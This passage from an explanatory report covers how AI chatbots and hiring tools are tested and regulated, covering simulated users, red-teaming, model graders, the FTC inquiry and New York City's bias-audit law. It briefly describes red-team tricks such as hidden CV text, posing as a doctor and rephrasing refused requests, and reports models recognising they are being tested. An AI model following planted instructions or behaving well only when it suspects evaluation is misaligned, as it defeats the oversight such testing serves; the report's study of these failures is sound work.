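Tests of customer service chatbots have a similar problem. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers of an airline or a shop on 165 tasks, then compared them with 31 models playing the same role. The models were too cooperative, which made the chatbot look more successful than it was with people. They gave complete information at the start and, when the chatbot made a mistake, tried something else instead of complaining. More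 capable models were not reliably better at playing customers.

Simulation may also hide poor service to particular groups. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria and found that simulated users represented speakers of African American and Indian English worst. The chatbot's success rate also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated users are useful for finding faults and comparing versions, but a company needs to test with real people, including speakers of different dialects, to estimate how often its customers will get the right answer.

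### Provoking harmful answers

Ordinary conversations rarely expose the worst failures, so testers also try to cause them, which is called red-teaming. A tester might write "recommend this candidate" in hidden white text on a CV, pretend to be a doctor to get information about a dangerous dose, or rephrase a refused request until the chatbot complies.

Red-teamers choose difficult cases, so the failure rate they find isn't an estimate of how often a system fails in normal use. Young and Matthews cite a test on end-of-life care in which experts found bias in a third of GPT-4o's replies to prompts meant to provoke it, but the share in everyday use could be far lower. Red-teaming is better for finding out which failures are possible and whether a repair works. Testers should repeat each attack, because one that works 2% of the time has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent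 attempts.

### Model graders

Companies often use another language model to grade conversations because there are thousands of them, too many for people to read. In the customer-service study, GPT-5.1 rated conversations higher overall than people did, by 18% of the scale. The study also checked automatically whether the chatbot had made the correct changes in the shop's or airline's database, but the results were only weakly related to how people judged the service.

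A grader is itself a classifier with false positives and false negatives, and a company can measure both by having people independently label a random sample of conversations. Suppose the grader catches 80% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If it flags 3% of all replies, the true harmful share *h* satisfies:

0.8*h* + 0.02(1 − *h*) = 0.03

The estimated rate of harmful replies is about 1.3%, less than half the reported rate, and two thirds of the flagged replies are harmless. The sample has to include replies the grader didn't flag, or the company can't discover what the grader misses. If people disagree with each other about what counts as harmful, they need clearer criteria before they can judge the grader.

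### Companion chatbots and the FTC's inquiry

Some chatbots harm their users without deciding anything about them. A companion chatbot, which talks like a friend or partner, might encourage a distressed teenager to hurt himself or withdraw from his family. General chatbots can pose similar risks when people confide in them. Nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) from GAO, the US Congress's audit agency.

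In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they "measure, test, and monitor for negative impacts before and after deployment", particularly on children and teenagers. These orders used the FTC's power to study an industry without a specific law enforcement purpose, unlike the subpoenas it sent to Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave the companies 45 days to reply. They had to describe their testing protocols and red-teaming and report monthly usage by age group, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*.

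As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have published any findings. The inquiry shows what the agency wanted to know about testing, but not whether the companies' tests were adequate.

A chatbot may respond well to a mention of self-harm in the first message but badly after weeks of affectionate conversation. Testers can place the same warning sign at message 5, 50 and 500 and compare the replies. They can use simulated users, because it would be wrong to expose distressed children to an untested product. Clinicians can write the scenarios and check the grades given to the replies. Some harms, such as growing dependence on the chatbot, may become visible only after launch, so the company also has to monitor complaints and patterns of use.

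Rare harms also take many test conversations to detect. Even if 3,000 independent conversations produce no harmful reply, the system could still produce one in 1,000 of every million conversations.

### Why the deployer has to run its own test

A supplier's general safety tests might show that a model refuses to explain how to build a weapon and rarely insults people, but they can't show whether it applies a particular insurer's policy correctly or understands that insurer's customers. The deployer adds its own prompt, documents and settings, and its staff decide what to do with the output. The 6% to 93% range in opioid doses came from different models and settings on the same cases, so a good result for one configuration is weak evidence about another.

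Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in one behavioural test. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will behave in real use.

This can affect paired tests too. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models identical applications under different names side by side, the models always ranked them equal. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. That figure fell to 2% when the applications also differed in quality. A deployer can make its test harder to recognise by submitting test cases one at a time, mixed in with real ones and in the same format.

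A supplier's update can make earlier results obsolete. In Gao and colleagues' study, OpenAI's models went from favouring White-sounding names by 2.1 points in 2023 to favouring Black-sounding names by 0.6 points in 2024, and showed no significant gap in 2026. A deployer should ask the supplier to keep the model version fixed and give notice of changes, and should keep a private set of test cases to rerun on each new version.

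Suppose it has 500 such cases, and two runs of the old version disagree on about 25 of them. If the new version disagrees with the old one on 60, staff should read those 60 before switching. Even if the number stays near 25, they should check whether the changes mostly go against the applicant.

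## Which other laws require testing, and are the required tests carried out?

Few American laws require private companies to test automated decision systems. The best-known exception is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires annual bias audits of some hiring tools. Researchers who checked 391 employers in 2023 found that only 18 had published an audit. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. The EU's testing requirements for high-risk systems are stricter than either law's, but they have been postponed until at least December 2027.

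| Rule | Subject of the test | Tester and timing | Who sees the result | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | Independent auditor, within the year before use | The public (a summary) | Enforced since July 2023 |
| Colorado, 2024 act | Risk of discrimination, in an impact assessment | Deployer, every year | The attorney general, on request | Repealed in May 2026 |
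| Colorado, SB 26-189 | None | None | No one | Starts in January 2027 |
| Connecticut, 2026 act | Bias, if the employer chooses to test | Employer, at any time | A court or commission, in a dispute | In force since October 2026 |
| California, employment rules | Bias, if the employer chooses to test | Employer, at any time | A court or agency, in a dispute | In force since October 2025 |
| California, privacy rules | Privacy risks, in a written assessment | Deployer, before use | The privacy regulator | Decision rules start in January 2027 |
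| EU AI Act | Accuracy, robustness and bias in the data | Developer, before sale | Regulators; deployers get accuracy figures | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| US federal agencies, memo M-25-21 | Expected performance in real use | The agency, before use | Mainly the agency | In force |

### State laws

Colorado's 2024 act covered high-risk AI systems in hiring, lending, housing, health care and several other fields. It would have required deployers to write an annual impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, known limitations and foreseeable risks of discrimination. Legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026 and then replaced the act in May, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026). CFO Dive reported that state officials had worried about the act's effect on innovation and competition.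 xAI had also argued, in the lawsuit mentioned earlier, that the duty to avoid "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague.

The replacement, SB 26-189, requires disclosure instead of testing. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), from 1 January 2027 developers must tell deployers about a system's intended uses, categories of training data and known limitations. Deployers must tell people that they use the system, explain its role within 30 days of an adverse decision, and offer human review on request. On its own, the duty to disclose known limitations gives developers little reason to test, because a developer that never tests its system will know of fewer limitations. The state's discrimination laws still apply, and Arnold & Porter notes that a company can't use a contract to escape liability for its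 own discriminatory use of a system.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that xAI's lawsuit might delay when the law takes effect, and the FTC's claim that federal law overrides it is also unresolved.

Connecticut encourages testing but doesn't require it. Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Joins the AI Hiring Law Wave* contrasts this approach with New York City's compulsory audits. Since 1 October 2026, a Connecticut employer accused of discrimination can't defend itself by blaming its screening tool, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). But a court or the state's human rights commission may consider the employer's anti-bias testing, including its "quality, efficacy, recency, and scope", according to the law firm Proskauer. This is a weak incentive, because neither has to consider the testing. If the testing found a gap and the employer ignored it, that would presumably help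 the applicant.

California's employment rules work similarly, and also let a court consider what the tests found and how the employer responded. The state's privacy rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's law. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) notes that these rules apply only to businesses covered by California's privacy law, so many systems will fall outside them. Covered businesses must assess the risks in writing but don't have to measure error rates for each group.

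Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect or to use postcodes as a proxy for race, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The state doesn't require testing, although an employer can hardly know whether its tool has such an effect without testing it. In June, Illinois postponed work on the detailed rules.

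### The EU, US federal agencies and NIST

The EU AI Act has the most detailed testing duties in the table. It treats systems for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, among others, as high-risk. Before selling such a system, the developer must test it against measures and thresholds set in advance. The developer must also use data that represent the people the system will affect, check those data for bias, and state the system's accuracy in the instructions for deployers. Outside biometrics, the developer generally certifies its own compliance. Some deployers, including public bodies and lenders that score applicants' credit, must also assess the risks to people's rights before first using a system.

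EU institutions agreed in May 2026 to delay these duties, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), and the delay became law in July. According to the National Law Review, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. There is therefore no evidence yet of how well companies will comply.

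Memo M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, requires US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI and write an impact assessment before using it. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The tests must reflect expected real-world results. If a supplier won't share the model or its data, the agency can run test cases through the system and study the output. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, but senior officials can waive requirements, and some pilots are exempt. The memo replaced a 2024 version that explicitly required agencies to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination.

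NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary. It advises organisations to test systems in conditions like those of actual use, evaluate them for bias, and involve assessors who didn't build them. It sets no maximum error rate, and a company can say it follows the framework without showing anyone a test result. But the framework can affect a company's liability. Texas law protects some companies that discover their own violations through testing, or through an internal review if they substantially follow a recognised framework such as NIST's.

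### State action over missing or misleading tests

A state without a specific testing law can still act against a company for failing to test. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. Her office alleged that Earnest had not tested its lending model for disparate impact. One of the model's inputs was the loan default rate among former students of the applicant's college. According to the office, this input disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants in approvals and loan terms.

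Earnest could have checked for this problem before launch by running the model with and without the college default rate and comparing approvals by group, using inferred race if necessary. The settlement requires the company to adopt written policies for its models, test them for unfair lending and report to the attorney general. Because the federal credit rule of July 2026 excludes disparate impact, a state bringing a similar case now would have to rely on its own laws.

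In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital patients' records. The state alleged that the company's advertised "severe hallucination rate" of below 1 in 100,000 was probably inaccurate. By the rule of thumb given earlier, showing that the rate is that low takes about 300,000 independent cases with no severe errors.

### What a Local Law 144 audit measures

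New York City's Local Law 144 covers tools that use machine learning or similar methods to help employers decide whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor calculates the ratio of selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The law doesn't require any particular action in response to the results, though other laws against discrimination still apply (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023).

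This kind of audit can't show whether the tool rejects good candidates, and it leaves out age and disability. If the tool produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, even though the employer may interview only those with the highest scores.

Comparing the shares of two groups that score above the median can hide a large gap in who gets interviewed. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores whose averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation (a common measure of spread). About 54% of one group and 46% of the other would score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. But if the employer interviewed only the top 5% of all applicants, about 6% of the first group and 4% of the second would get interviews, a ratio of about 0.66.

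The audit must come before use, but it normally relies on records of earlier use. An employer that is new to a tool can rely on other employers' records. If there aren't enough records, the auditor can use "test data", for which the city sets no standards. The city doesn't allow auditors to infer applicants' race, so the comparison excludes people who didn't state it.

### How many employers comply

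For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched 391 employers' websites in autumn 2023 as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices telling candidates about a tool. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses.

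The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used a covered tool, and others may have posted the audit where the students couldn't find it. The 14 audits would mean that about 10% complied if half of the 267 employers used a covered tool, or about 50% if only a tenth did. The researchers call it "null compliance" when outsiders can't tell a violation from an exemption.

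The researchers also contacted employers and received 26 replies. In 23, the employer said the law didn't apply to it. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs, in order to comply with the law. This is the clearest sign in the study that the law changed an employer's behaviour, although it doesn't show whether applicants were better off.

The city's enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement, described in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% of them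 never reached the department. All 32 companies had published an audit, so neither check could show how many other companies should have published one.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the operator told one test caller to take her complaint to the employer it was about. Their firm, DCI, sells bias audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, but declined to research why so few people complained or to create a process for finding violations without relying on complaints.

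Enforcement may become stricter. Sam Levine, who led the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection under Khan, now runs the department, which has more money and staff and a new data analysis division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to companies, lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities. The city's own software poses a similar problem because the city relies on its agencies to say which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

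### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. The law requires a new audit each year, but they could find a 2024 follow-up report for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

In 53% of the later study's audits, at least one group's ratio was below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. *Null Compliance* found only nine such ratios out of 386, or 2.3%. These percentages differ partly because the first counts audits and the second counts individual ratios, and each audit contains many ratios. If 2.3% of ratios are below 0.8, an audit that reports 20 independent ratios has about a 37% chance of including at least one below 0.8. The later study also covered many more audits.

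Missing data make even the favourable ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Suppose a tool selected 45% of the 100 applicants known to be Black and 50% of the most favoured group, a ratio of 0.9, and the race of another 50 applicants was unknown. If all 50 were Black and the tool had rejected them all, the true rate would be 45 ÷ 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If it had selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27.

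Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the audits that disclosed how much data was missing. In this extreme case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That share fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones. The second figure is more realistic, but it still means that readers can't rely on many of the passing results.

Some audits contained no information about the tool. About 16% of the reports used test data, and in some of these the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores will show little or no bias between groups, whatever the real tool does. Other reports appeared to repeat the same results for different employers. The law allows employers to pool their records, but an applicant to one company then can't tell how much of the data came from it.

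Employers may also withhold bad results. *Null Compliance* cites interviews in which auditors said that many of the tools they knew of, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had removed an audit with two ratios below 0.8 without explaining why. Published audits therefore probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are, though this evidence doesn't prove that employers are hiding results on a large scale.

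### How systems escape the rules

An employer decides for itself whether Local Law 144 covers its tool. The city's rules apply only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives a CV screener's score 40% of the weight and two interviews 30% each therefore needs an audit, while one that gives the same screener's score 30% and the interviews 35% each doesn't. These weights may exist only in the employer's internal documents.

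Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, says companies whose managers play the predominant role in decisions can properly treat themselves as exempt. State legislators have proposed bills to close this gap. The exemption rests on the assumption that a manager with the final say will correct the tool's mistakes, but Rite Aid's staff often failed to do so, and managers can't correct a mistaken ranking if they never see the applicants the tool ranked last.

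Other laws have similar limits. California's privacy rules cover only systems that replace or substantially replace human decisions, so they don't cover a system if someone who understands its output and can change the decision reviews that output. Colorado's new law applies when a system "materially influences" a decision. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asks the state to narrow its draft rule on when to presume such influence. A narrow definition spares companies from testing trivial tools, but it also gives them a reason to describe important tools as minor.

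*Null Compliance* recommends defining coverage by the system's purpose, so any software that scores or ranks applicants would need an audit, regardless of how the employer says it uses the score. This rule would be much easier to enforce because an inspector could check what the software does without reconstructing how each manager made a decision. It would also cover some tools that hardly affect anyone, but the law could allow a shorter test for those.

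### Who should do the testing

A developer has the best access to the model and its training data, and can spread the cost of a test over all its customers. But it wants to sell the product, so it may choose favourable test conditions or, as Evolv allegedly did, help to remove bad findings from the report. It also doesn't know what threshold each customer will set or what the customer's staff will do.

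The deployer knows these things and has records of its own applicants. Local Law 144 also makes the deployer, not the company that built the tool, responsible for the audit. Yet *Null Compliance* notes that employers and their auditors usually don't have access to the model and training data. If a test found a serious fault, the deployer might have to abandon a tool it had already paid for.

An independent auditor has less reason to hide problems than the company it audits, but that company normally chooses and pays the auditor. Local Law 144 bars auditors with a financial interest in the employer or developer, and the city keeps no list of approved auditors. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that stated whether tools had "passed" its standards, and they found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that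 the city's rules also don't specify how auditors should gain access to a system, what evidence they should collect or how to interpret it.

Liability gives all three a reason to avoid unfavorable test results. The fine for violating Local Law 144 is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio below 0.8 could be used as evidence in one. An employer might therefore prefer risking the fine to publishing the ratio. A law could reduce this problem by giving limited protection to companies that promptly report a gap and fix it. Complete immunity would go too far, because it would leave the people already harmed without a remedy.

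Testing is best divided between the developer and the deployer. The developer should test the system before sale and give deployers the full results. The deployer should then test it on its own applicants, with its own threshold and staff. For decisions as serious as those about jobs or housing, an independent auditor should check both tests, with access guaranteed by contract. The auditor should send every completed audit directly to the regulator so that companies can't withhold unfavorable ones.

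### The case against mandatory tests

Opponents of mandates argue that the costs are high and poorly understood. Crenshaw complains that Colorado has published no estimate of what its draft rules would cost businesses, and asks for at least 12 months to comply once the rules are final. Technology and banking groups have also asked for more time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Colorado law requires no testing, so these complaints provide little evidence of what a test would cost. But it is reasonable to ask for an estimate, and it would be equally reasonable before a state introduced compulsory audits.

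Audits would cost small firms more per decision. If an audit cost $20,000, an employer that hired 1,000 people a year would pay $20 per hire, and one that hired ten would pay $2,000. A small employer would also have too few applicants for a useful comparison between groups. It might stop using the tool, which would harm applicants if the manager who made the decisions instead was more biased.

Mandates can also lead to audits that meet the rules but reveal nothing useful, as New York's experience suggests. An employer that publishes results based on random scores has spent money without informing applicants, who may even take the audit as proof that the tool is fair. The city could have avoided much of this with clearer rules. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public collection of audits, a standard format and a ban on overwriting old results. Minimum standards for test data would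 matter at least as much, because making audits easier to find and compare doesn't help if their data are meaningless.

Supporters of mandates reply that, without testing, people lose jobs or homes through errors they can't detect. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked Colorado in October 2026 to strengthen its draft rules. Voluntary testing also has a weakness, since the companies with the worst systems have the most to lose by publishing results.

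The burden on small firms is a good reason to put more of the duty on developers, as the EU does. A developer with 500 small customers could run one large test on their combined records and divide the $20,000 among them, at $40 each. Each customer would still need to check its own threshold and how its staff use the results, but wouldn't have to repeat the statistical work. Colorado's 2024 act instead exempted many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the impact assessment. This saves small firms money, but an error affects the applicants they reject as much as it would at a large firm.
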